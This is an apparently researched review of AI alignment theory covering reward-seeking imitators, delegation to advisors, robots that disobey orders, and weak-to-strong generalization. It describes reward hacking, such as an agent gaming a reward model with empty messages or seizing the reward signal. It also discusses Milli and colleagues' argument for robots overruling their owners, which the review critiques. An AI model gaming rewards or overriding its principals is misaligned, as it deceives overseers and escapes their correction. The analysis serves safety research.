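The theorem shows that there is a plan that earns nearly maximal reward while incurring little penalty. The plan is dangerous only if earning that much reward means doing harm, for instance by taking control of the reward signal, which Cohen and colleagues think is plausible for a very capable agent. The problem comes from combining reward-seeking with imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that an advanced system trained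 only to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was another model's score of how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitation. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral's behaviour was limited to 10 or 20 nats.

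The agent learned to send empty messages. The student often answered with silence, which the scoring model rated as neutral, giving half the maximum reward. Most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came in the first few messages. After that, Mixtral also assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing added little divergence. The agents allowed 20 nats of divergence also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

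The agent could stay within 10 nats of Mixtral without staying within 10 nats of human teachers. Cohen and colleagues argue, without having measured it directly, that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you". When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

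In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the agents sent empty messages about as often as in shorter ones when the budget was 10 nats, and more often when it was 20. A low average divergence per word can therefore be misleading, because an agent can use its budget early to make a lasting change.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily push an imitation into simple behaviour that the humans it imitates would not show. It does not test whether plans with nearly maximal reward are simple in general, and the behaviour it produced, rude silence, is far from catastrophic.

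### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of the most probable models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking for help. If one model assigns a 30% probability to opening the valve and another assigns 0%, the imitator leaves the valve shut with probability 70%, asks for help with probability 30%, and never opens the valve on its own.

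As long as the correct model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, except when it asks for help. Any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second. This solves the problem with the triangle inequality. The correct model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the model's initial weight and α is a parameter that controls the size of the set. Lowering α enlarges the set.

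If the demonstrator never takes an action, neither does the imitator. But if the demonstrator sometimes errs, the imitator can be less safe than the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator takes a risky action 10% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. A wrong model of the demonstrator also assigns the risky action a probability of 10%, but assigns the safe one only 50% and a third action 40%. The imitator then takes the risky action on its own 10% of the time and asks the demonstrator 40% of the time. The demonstrator chooses the risky action in a tenth of those cases, which adds 4%, so the total risk is 14%, compared with 10% for the demonstrator alone.

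Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a limit on how much such risks can build up, but it is very loose. With two actions, 1,000 steps, an α of 0.01 and a correct model that starts with half the weight, the bound is useful only if the demonstrator's own chance of disaster is below one in 10^10,000. In practice, the guarantee is useful only for demonstrators who never cause the disaster.

The imitator did much better in a small simulation than the theory guarantees. It stood in for a travel agent choosing restaurants for three clients, each of whom would quit if there was strong evidence that the choices didn't match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, each with about 12,000 recommendations to make, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. The test was favourable because the correct model was one of only about half a million candidates.

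With a realistic number of candidate models, an imitator could have to ask far too many questions. Commenting on Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined N equally likely models of a person, only one of them correct, and N dangerous decisions. On one of these decisions, not known in advance, all the wrong models give the same catastrophic answer. On each of the others, one wrong model labels the right answer catastrophic, while every other model gives that answer. The imitator can't tell the two kinds of decision apart, so it has to ask the person every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to one over the correct model's initial weight, which Christiano thought would be astronomically small.

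Cohen agreed that the overhead could be that high, and said his proven bound was even higher, but he thought such coordination among treacherous models was unrealistic. Kosoy sketched a rule with lower overhead, which depends mainly on the ratio of the treacherous models' initial weight to the correct model's. Christiano accepted the rule for predictable humans, but thought the ratio might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

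Nobody has yet found a practical way to build the imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of probable models. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on such a group without a strong argument that it covers every important possibility.

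## Separating better performance than the teacher from greater safety

Cohen and Hutter's agent can learn to get more reward than its teacher. Some theorems guarantee much larger gains, up to nearly optimal performance with a teacher who has almost no skill. These gains are in reward and do not by themselves make the agent safer than its teacher.

### An advisor who is safe but unskilled

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent can act or delegate at each step. If it delegates, an advisor chooses the action, and the agent sees the action and what happens next. Regret compares the agent, from the first step, with the best policy for the true environment, so the full loss from falling into an avoidable trap counts towards regret.

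The advisor must be ε-sane, meaning that in every state it never takes an action that leads into a trap, and it takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. It must therefore avoid traps without fail, but it can otherwise perform very badly. For example, on a route with 20 junctions that each have ten safe exits, only one of them right, a driver who never crashes but picks exits at random has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of a perfect trip. An agent that learns the right exit at each junction can make that trip nearly every time.

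The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment responds and how the advisor behaves. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities and plans as if it were true. Before acting, it checks the planned action against every hypothesis still on the list. If any of them gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action in that state, the agent delegates to the advisor. Otherwise, it treats the action as safe and takes it.

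Under this rule, the agent infers safety entirely from the advisor's habits. One hypothesis on the list is true, and under that hypothesis a sane advisor takes only actions that avoid traps, so any action the advisor might take is safe. Rather than wait for certainty, the agent drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold η. With N hypotheses, it drops the true one with probability at most η(N − 1), which is 0.9% for ten hypotheses and an η of 0.001.

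Whenever the agent delegates, the remaining hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice gives the agent information about which hypothesis is true. The agent starts with only ln N nats of uncertainty about this, which limits the expected number of delegations to about ln N/(ηε), ignoring constants.

The agent discounts future rewards, and H is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter. For a fixed list of hypotheses, Kosoy's bound on average regret per step shrinks like H^(−1/4), while the bound on delegations grows like H^(1/4). Raising H from ten thousand to 100 million makes the regret bound ten times smaller and the delegation bound ten times larger.

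The guarantee is circular about traps, because it requires an advisor that already avoids them all, but not about reward, because the advisor may earn very little. Kosoy points out that an agent that always delegated to the advisor could fail to achieve any meaningful bound.

### Ten harmless actions and one trap

Suppose there are ten harmless actions. One gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the advisor chooses among them at random. The advisor averages 0.1 per step and is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1.

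The agent has ten hypotheses, one for each action that might pay, and all of them correctly describe the advisor as choosing at random. Every action therefore passes the safety check, and the agent never needs to delegate. It tries the action favoured by the hypothesis it has drawn, and a payment of 0 rules that hypothesis out. At most nine intervals can start with a wrong hypothesis, so with intervals of 100 steps the agent loses at most 900 steps of reward. Its average over 100 million steps is almost exactly 1. Kosoy's general bound is much looser. Even with its unspecified constant set to 1, it guarantees nothing here until H exceeds about 90 million.

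The agent ends up earning ten times as much as its advisor, but it is no safer, because there was no danger to avoid.

Suppose there is also an eleventh action, a trap that leads to zero reward forever, and the advisor takes it by mistake once in a thousand steps. The advisor is then no longer sane for any ε, so the theorem does not apply. Suppose also that the agent knows exactly how often the advisor takes each action, but one of its eleven hypotheses wrongly implies that the trap is the action that gives reward. Every hypothesis gives the advisor a 0.001 probability of taking the trap, and because this is positive, the trap passes the safety rule's check. The agent has a 1 in 11 chance of drawing the wrong hypothesis first and taking the trap, which makes it about 90 times as likely as the advisor to do so on the first step.

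The agent does better if it wrongly believes that the advisor never makes mistakes. The ten hypotheses that treat the eleventh action as a trap then imply that the advisor would never take it, so the agent has to delegate to try it. At each delegation, the advisor has about a 10% chance of choosing the rewarding action, which ends the agent's uncertainty, and a 0.1% chance of falling into the trap. The total risk is at most about 1%, whereas the advisor acting alone for 10,000 steps would almost certainly be trapped. As at the chemical plant, leaving fewer decisions to a fallible advisor lowers the risk, but Kosoy's theorem doesn't establish this because none of the agent's hypotheses describes the advisor correctly.

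A designer could also change the rule so that an action passes only if the advisor takes it more than, say, 1% of the time. That would exclude the trap and keep the ten harmless actions. But it works only if the advisor's fatal mistakes are rarer than the cutoff in every state, and someone would have to find evidence for that.

### Learning from a measured reward

Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor because it sees rewards as well as the advisor's actions. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) similarly used measured errors to train parsers, programs that work out which word in a sentence depends on which. The parser makes a series of choices as it reads and is scored on the share of words it attaches to the right parent word. At each choice during training, it tries every available action, finishes the sentence using either the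 teacher's policy or its own, picked at random, and compares the resulting errors.

The parser scored 90.5% with the best possible teacher and 89.4% with a bad one that chose arbitrarily among the legal actions. When the bad teacher always finished parsing the sentence, the score dropped to 75.8%, because the parser then judged each choice by what a bad parser would do next.

Chang and colleagues prove that the parser will either be substantially better than its teacher, or be competitive with it and hard to improve by changing any single decision. They also prove that the number of updates needed to reach a policy that no single change would improve can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

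The method needs correct parses to measure errors against, and it must be free to try every action. A wrong parse in training does no harm, but at the chemical plant, trying every action would include opening the drain valve on a hot tank. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also aims to surpass an imperfect expert, partly because recordings of such experts are easier to obtain than data verified as optimal.

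A learner can sometimes do without a reward signal if it knows what the reward depends on. *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2008) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, observable features, with unknown weights. Given enough examples, the learner does nearly as well as the expert and may do substantially better. For example, suppose passengers like both speed and smoothness, but nobody knows in what proportion. A learner that drives faster and more smoothly than the expert is better whatever the weights are. But if the designers left distance from cyclists off the list of features, the learner may gain speed by passing cyclists more closely. The proof's assumption would then be false, and nothing in the learner's data would show it.

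Cohen and colleagues' paper on asymptotically optimal agents introduced Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. When it isn't deferring, it does whatever it believes will bring the most reward. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, it eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor while deferring less and less.

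Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, while deferring on about 7% of steps. Mentee avoided traps while exploring because the mentor knew where they were, and it learned where to go from the reward. But Cohen and colleagues write that "there is no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole". Mentee might generalise badly from what it has seen and enter a trap while pursuing reward.

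*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026) does prove safety throughout learning, but it also starts from a safe teacher. The teacher is a cautious policy that the agent can fall back on, and the agent has a budget for expected harm. At each step, the agent adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if it took its planned action and then switched to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, it switches immediately. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within budget in every training episode while its average reward approaches that of the best policy within budget. They assume that the cautious policy meets the budget under every model of the environment that the agent initially considers plausible.

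In a test of the method, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The agent started from a cautious policy built with a simulator. It learned to earn about twice that policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout training.

This agent may still be less safe than its teacher. If the budget allows 25 units of expected harm and the cautious policy would cause 5, the agent can cause up to five times as much harm in pursuit of reward and still satisfy the guarantee.

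### Imitating many teachers at once

A learner can also surpass its teachers just by copying them, without a reward signal, if the teachers make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style programs to predict the next move in records of human chess games, with separate programs for players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The first two reached ratings of around 1500, but the third did not surpass its best teachers.

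The gain depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as the players in its data did. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator of this kind can't beat its best teacher, because its expected reward is the average of its teachers' expected rewards. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote.

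Suppose every player makes the best move 40% of the time and each of two different blunders 30% of the time. An imitator at temperature 1 also makes the best move 40% of the time, while one at a temperature near zero almost always makes it. But if every player makes the same blunder 60% of the time, lowering the temperature to near zero makes the imitator blunder almost every time.

Lowering the temperature of the model trained on the weakest players raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by much more in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because stronger players' moves vary less, and they did find less variety in the positions they could measure. They stress that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

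Copying can improve safety as well as performance. The advisor who takes the trap once in a thousand steps takes each harmless action about a hundred times as often. An imitator at a temperature near zero would never take the trap, which would make it safer than its teacher. But it would also drop rare precautions, such as a test that reveals a fatal condition but that only one doctor in ten orders.

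Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later examined what helps when teachers share errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, they trained language models on statements about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts who were often wrong. When the experts' errors were independent, a model trained on statements from 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, although each expert knew only 20% of the facts.

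Where most people share a misconception, a majority vote reinforces it. A model can still do better than every expert if people write more about subjects they know well, because correct statements then make up a larger share of its training data on each subject. With enough such experts, models reached near-perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. To improve safety in this way, people who understand a hazard must write about it more than those who don't. This may not happen if they work under confidentiality agreements or if popular advice on the hazard is wrong.

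Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that required combining facts from two experts, so no single expert could answer them. Models answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy, and more than 60% when they could write out the intermediate step. A model that has facts about two chemicals from different sources might likewise recognise a danger that neither source knew about. But the experiment only scored answers to questions, so it doesn't show that a model would act on the danger.

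Whether errors are independent or shared also affects what designers can gain by voting among overseers or by training a strong student on a weak supervisor's labels.

### When obedience is the limit

All these learners outperform their teachers by sometimes doing what the teacher would not have done. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot that follows every order does exactly as well as those orders, so it can do better than the human only by sometimes disobeying. The same reasoning applies to safety, because an obedient robot also carries out fatal orders. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

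In the model, a person and a robot have the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the robot tries to infer the weights from the person's orders. The person makes mistakes but is more likely to choose a better option than a worse one. Each round is independent, so nothing the robot does now affects its later choices.

Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has a correct model of the person giving it orders, its best policy is to act on its estimate of what that person wants. In expectation, this policy never does worse than obeying, and it does strictly better unless the person always gives the best order. If 70% of the orders are optimal, the robot eventually obeys about 70% of the time and almost always acts optimally. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though the robot also takes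 longer to learn what the person wants.

The result depends on the robot's model being right. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a robot whose model included irrelevant features still did better than an obedient one. A robot whose model was missing relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had obeyed.

Suppose a delivery robot considers only distance and tolls, and its owner orders a longer, more expensive route to avoid a school playground. No weighting of distance and tolls makes that route best, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and drives past the playground. Misjudging how often the owner makes mistakes matters less. Milli and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the robot's actions if the robot uses the weights that make the past orders most likely.

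Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulations. For each one, it works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence about the person. If its model contains the right features, it should nearly always find that it would have obeyed. If it would have disobeyed too often, it remains obedient from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience for now.

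The test is weakest when a missing feature rarely matters but could be fatal. If the playground affects one order in a thousand, ten orders have about a 1% chance of including one that would reveal the problem. The robot would probably pass the test and start overruling its owner with the playground still missing from its model. In Milli and colleagues' model, that error would lose only one round's reward, because the rounds are independent and there are no traps. The theorem therefore supports disobedience as a way to improve average performance, but it doesn't show that a disobedient robot would cause fewer catastrophes.

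## Testing whether a student copies its weak supervisor's errors

Milli and colleagues' robot does better than it would by obeying every order, because it infers which orders were mistakes. A language model trained on a less capable supervisor's labels has a similar problem, because nobody tells it which labels are wrong. If the model can learn the task despite the errors, a person could train it to recognise dangers that the person often misses, but if it copies the labels, errors included, it will miss the same dangers.

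Whether a student copies its weak supervisor's errors is hard to test directly, because the test needs a system that knows more than its human supervisors and a way to check its answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human. Their experiments started the research on strong models becoming more accurate than the weak labels they learned from, which they named weak-to-strong generalization.

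### Measuring how much of the gap a student closes

The experiment uses three models. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, and it becomes the supervisor. The supervisor then labels new examples, getting some of them wrong, and a stronger model trains on those labels alone. This is the student. Another copy of the stronger model trains on correct labels, which shows how well the student could have done with a perfect supervisor. The researchers test all three on fresh examples with known answers and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

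PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − supervisor).

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the wrong labels did no harm.

In one of Burns and colleagues' tests, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A newer vision model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. The PGR is therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%. A higher PGR does not always mean a more accurate student. A less capable student reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was 58% because it would have reached only 63.7% with correct labels.

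The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. Burns and colleagues had the models answer 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, find the best first move in chess puzzles, and predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The last task is called reward modelling because developers use the resulting model's scores as the reward when training a chatbot. The table gives the PGR for each task.

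| Task | Ordinary training on weak labels | With the most helpful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and largest student, up from about 25% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher, especially for larger students |
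| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | About 30–40%, but only with correct labels to show when to stop training |

For the language questions, it helped to add a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. For chess, it helped to use a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling puzzles for the next. For reward modelling, it helped to train the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences.

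The weak result on reward modelling matters most for oversight, because a reward model replaces the overseer in comparing answers. If a supervisor picked the preferred reply 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a PGR of 10% would bring the student to only 62%. Burns and colleagues conclude that, without further research, current methods of training on human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models.

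The basic effect is easy to reproduce. EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with eight billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Attempts to increase the gain mostly failed. Relabelling the data with the student and training a fresh copy did not help consistently, nor did removing the labels that looked most suspicious. Results were better with the confidence term on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

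Research in 2025 and 2026 has focused on when the effect appears and disappears, mostly in models simple enough to analyse mathematically. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) also cites a large 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding labels beyond a certain number pushed the gain towards zero, even when the student was far more capable than its teacher.

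The original experiments had already shown signs of this. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language questions and 5 on reward modelling. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. On yes-or-no questions, this is possible only if the students repeat some of the supervisors' mistakes.

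### The same error rate with different errors

Suppose someone labels photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous and gets 20% of them wrong. How much a student can learn from these labels depends on which photographs they got wrong.

If the labeller knows mushrooms well but keeps hitting the wrong key, every photograph has the same 20% chance of a wrong label. Among 25 photographs of one species, about five labels will be wrong, and the chance that most of them are wrong is about 1 in 2,700. A student that groups the photographs as one species and gives them all the same label will almost certainly be right. With more photographs, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks towards zero. The same is true for any rate of random error below one half.

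Now suppose that the labeller never hits the wrong key but believes that death caps, which are deadly, are edible, and makes the same kind of mistake about other species that fill a fifth of the photographs. Every photograph of a death cap then gets a wrong label, however many there are. These labels follow a consistent rule, which a capable student can learn. If training rewards only agreement with the labels, the best possible student is a perfect copy of the labeller, and more data brings the student closer to being one.

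The student may still avoid the error, because its data is always limited and the labeller's rule may be harder to learn than the truth. For example, if the student already groups death caps with other deadly species, it has to learn an exception to call them edible.

Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors to test how much the type of error matters. In one experiment, the student answered science questions from a fixed list of features, and each supervisor used only some of those features. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor's labels. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student did much better than its labels. In a more extreme test on the language tasks, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, which made it trivial to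 copy. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to 5% with the confidence term.

In the main experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Their students had no particular practice at predicting the mistakes of small language models. A future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes, so it may easily learn to copy human errors.

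### When disagreement means improvement

If a student has learned from a supervisor and still disagrees with it, the disagreement may be a measure of how much the student has improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor.

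All three quantities are average squared differences between numerical predictions. Suppose the supervisor scores the toxicity of mushrooms from 0 to 1, with an average squared error of 0.10. If the average squared difference between the student's scores and the supervisor's is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06.

The theorem assumes that the student chooses, from the set of functions it can learn, the one closest to the supervisor's labels. This set must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. That is true if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network. The set must also contain the true function, a condition called realizability. It need not contain the supervisor's function.

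The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem, treating each function as a point and squared error as squared distance. Suppose the functions the student can represent form a straight line through the truth, and the supervisor is a point off that line. The student moves to the nearest point on the line, which makes a right angle. The supervisor's squared distance from the truth (0.10) is therefore the sum of its squared distance from the student (0.04), which is their disagreement, and the student's squared distance from the truth (0.06). The student removes the first part of the error because it can't represent it, and copies the second part in full. For other convex sets the angle can be wider, and the gain is then larger than the disagreement.

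On this account, a student improves on its supervisor only if it cannot represent some of the supervisor's errors. If it is flexible enough to reproduce the supervisor's function exactly, the disagreement between them is zero, and so is the gain that the theorem guarantees. The student must also be capable enough to represent the truth, but making it more capable makes it harder to keep it from representing the supervisor's errors too.

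Real models meet the conditions only roughly. When Charikar and colleagues trained models to predict properties of molecules, the gain rose with the disagreement, and the formula helped them choose the best of several students. But on one dataset, the formula predicted an error of 0.90 for the chosen student, whose actual error was 1.07. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) also reports gains smaller than the formula predicted in language and vision tasks. Much of the gap came from a failure of realizability, since the strong models still made errors after training on correct labels. Even a small failure can matter, because Charikar and colleagues' bound grows by a term proportional to √ε, where ε is the squared error of the best function in the student's set. An ε of 0.0001 therefore adds something on the order of 0.01.

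Disagreement can also mean the student has got worse. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the disagreement matched the accuracy the student lost. The same happened without a swap when the larger network had too little data to learn good features. Someone who sees only the two models' answers can't tell whether disagreement reflects a gain or a loss in accuracy. Treating it as a gain requires separate evidence that the student can represent the truth.

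### How a student corrects a label

For tasks with yes-or-no answers, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes label correction, in which the student answers correctly where the supervisor was wrong, from coverage expansion, in which the student answers correctly where the supervisor gave no answer.

Their example is a crude rule for sorting film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and gives no label otherwise. A student that only counts words could learn this rule exactly, and would then be no better than the rule. A student that uses a language model's representation of meaning would have more difficulty copying the rule's errors. For example, the rule wrongly labels "I had a horrible week, and this film saved it" as negative, but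 the review is close in meaning to many positive reviews with correct labels. To copy the error, the student would have to give different answers to reviews that it represents as nearly the same.

Lang and colleagues measure this with an expansion constant c. Roughly, if c is 0.8, any sizeable share of the correctly labelled reviews that the student could get right has close neighbours among at least 0.8 times that share of the mislabelled ones. If the student always gives close neighbours the same answer, and a fraction α of the labels is wrong, then, under some further conditions,

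student's error ≤ share of labels the student contradicts + α(1 − 3c/2).

Suppose 10% of the supervisor's labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 10% of all the labels. With c = 0, the upper bound on the student's error rate is 20%, because the student might have kept every wrong label and changed only right ones. With c = 0.8, the bound is 10% − 2% = 8%, which is lower than the supervisor's 10%.

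In the experiment, label correction worked for negative reviews and failed for positive ones. Of the negative reviews that the rule labelled, the rule got 11% wrong, and the student got at most 4% wrong in five training runs. Of the positive reviews that the rule labelled, the rule got 33% wrong and the student got up to 35% wrong. The measured value of c was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones. On reviews without a label, the student was wrong on at most 16% of negative and 29% of positive ones, which is much better than guessing.

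If the two kinds of labelled review were equally common, the average error would be 22% for the rule and 19.5% for the student. Someone who saw only the averages would report an improvement and not notice that the student was slightly worse on positive reviews.

The same analysis suggests why a blind spot is hard to correct. If the labeller calls every death cap edible, the photographs most like any death cap are other death caps, which are also mislabelled. The theorem also requires that fewer than half of the labels be wrong in each group of cases it treats separately, so it does not apply to death caps as a group of their own.

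A student can still learn a warning sign that its supervisor doesn't know. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study a case in which some pictures of a dog show its face, some its tail and some both. The weak supervisor can use faces but not tails, so it labels only half of the tail-only pictures correctly. It labels pictures with both correctly because of the face, and the student can learn what tails look like from these pictures. Oh and colleagues prove that with enough data, the student reaches almost zero error while still contradicting some of the supervisor's labels. In their experiments, students that kept training until they matched every label became about as inaccurate as the supervisor.

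Something similar might work for gas leaks. If a supervisor recognises leaks only by smell, but many of those leaks also produce a pattern on a pressure gauge, a student might learn the pattern and then catch leaks that have no smell. However, the theorem requires leaks with both signs to be common compared with leaks that show only the gauge pattern. It also assumes that the supervisor's labels on the odourless leaks are no better or worse than coin tosses, whereas a supervisor who relies on smell would label all of them as safe.

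### Limits on the gain

More recent theory calculates how large the gain can be. Much of it uses random-feature networks, in which the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts only the output layer.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, divide the teacher's error into variance, which comes from noise in the particular data the teacher learned from, and bias, which would remain without that noise. They ask whether the student's error falls faster than the teacher's as the amount of data grows. If the teacher's settings are not optimal and its error is mostly variance, a student with well-chosen settings can always achieve a faster rate. If the error is mostly bias, the student can do so in some cases. A student can sometimes reach the best possible rate even when the teacher's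 error does not shrink at all. But if the teacher is optimally tuned, no student can improve on its rate.

In this model, the teacher's bias comes from its limited size and data and from a penalty on complicated answers. The labels it learned from were still right on average, so it is more like a labeller who has studied too little than one who studied from a book with the wrong picture of a death cap. The result on bias is therefore not a reason for optimism about blind spots.

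A student can benefit from its teacher's labels even if it is no stronger than the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi give the two the same abilities and training method, and train both to the end. The student can then beat the teacher only if the number of labels is within a certain range (or, in some cases, one of two separate ranges), because it learns too little of the truth from too few labels and can reproduce the teacher's noise if it has too many. *What Makes a Strong Model?*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), likewise describes the student as a filter for noise left over from the teacher's training.

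A student's gain from stopping early is also limited. Medvedev and colleagues showed in 2025 that in random-feature networks the student's error cannot be smaller than the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.01 can therefore produce a student with an error of 0.0001 at best. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) uses formulas that closely match simulations to work out when a student comes within a constant factor of this limit.

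A student outperforms its teacher when the truth consists of patterns of a single degree of complexity and training stops at the right time. The student learns simple patterns faster than complicated ones. Many of the teacher's mistakes are patterns more complicated than the truth, so a student that stops training once it has learned the truth will have learned few of those mistakes. If the truth mixes patterns of different complexity, each may need a different stopping time, and the gain can be smaller. A student that never stops training ends up reproducing its teacher. The right stopping time depends on how complicated the truth is and how wrong the teacher is, and someone with only the teacher's labels may know neither.

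### Rare disasters and average accuracy

These results show that a student can become safer than its supervisor as well as more accurate. If a supervisor recognises each death cap 80% of the time and its misses are random, a student with enough examples could recognise nearly all death caps. Such a supervisor knows what a death cap looks like but doesn't identify it reliably.

The experiments give much less evidence that a student will notice dangers its supervisor consistently overlooks. They measure average accuracy, which rare disasters barely affect. Suppose a supervisor judges a million proposed actions and gets 100,000 wrong. 99,900 of the errors are random slips on harmless or mildly harmful actions, and the other 100 are lethal actions that it always approves. A student corrects every slip but copies the 100 lethal approvals. Its accuracy is 99.99%, compared with 90% for the supervisor.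 If the strong model would make no errors after training on correct labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 99.9%, even though the student approves as many lethal actions as its supervisor.

Errors like these 100 could also become more frequent if developers train another system to win the student's approval, because that system would be rewarded for finding actions that the student wrongly approves. The Road Runner agent of Saunders and colleagues found such actions with its classifier. Burns and colleagues say they have not tested this kind of pressure.

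They answer the worry about blind spots, however, by arguing that the labels don't have to teach the student what is dangerous, because it may already know. A model that has read books about mushrooms knows that death caps kill people. It only has to learn that its task is to pick out poisonous mushrooms, and labels that are mostly right may be enough to teach it that. Safety would then be limited much more by the student's knowledge than by the supervisor's.

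Some of their results support this view. The vision model that learned from AlexNet had never been trained on labelled photographs before, so it must have already formed useful categories. On some of the language tasks, the researchers used correct labels to train a simple readout that extracted answers from the student's internal activity. The readout was 72% accurate before the student trained on weak labels and 78% accurate afterward, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct labels. Training on weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to find inside the student. But the readout needed correct labels, and the student's answers were noticeably less accurate than the readout's.

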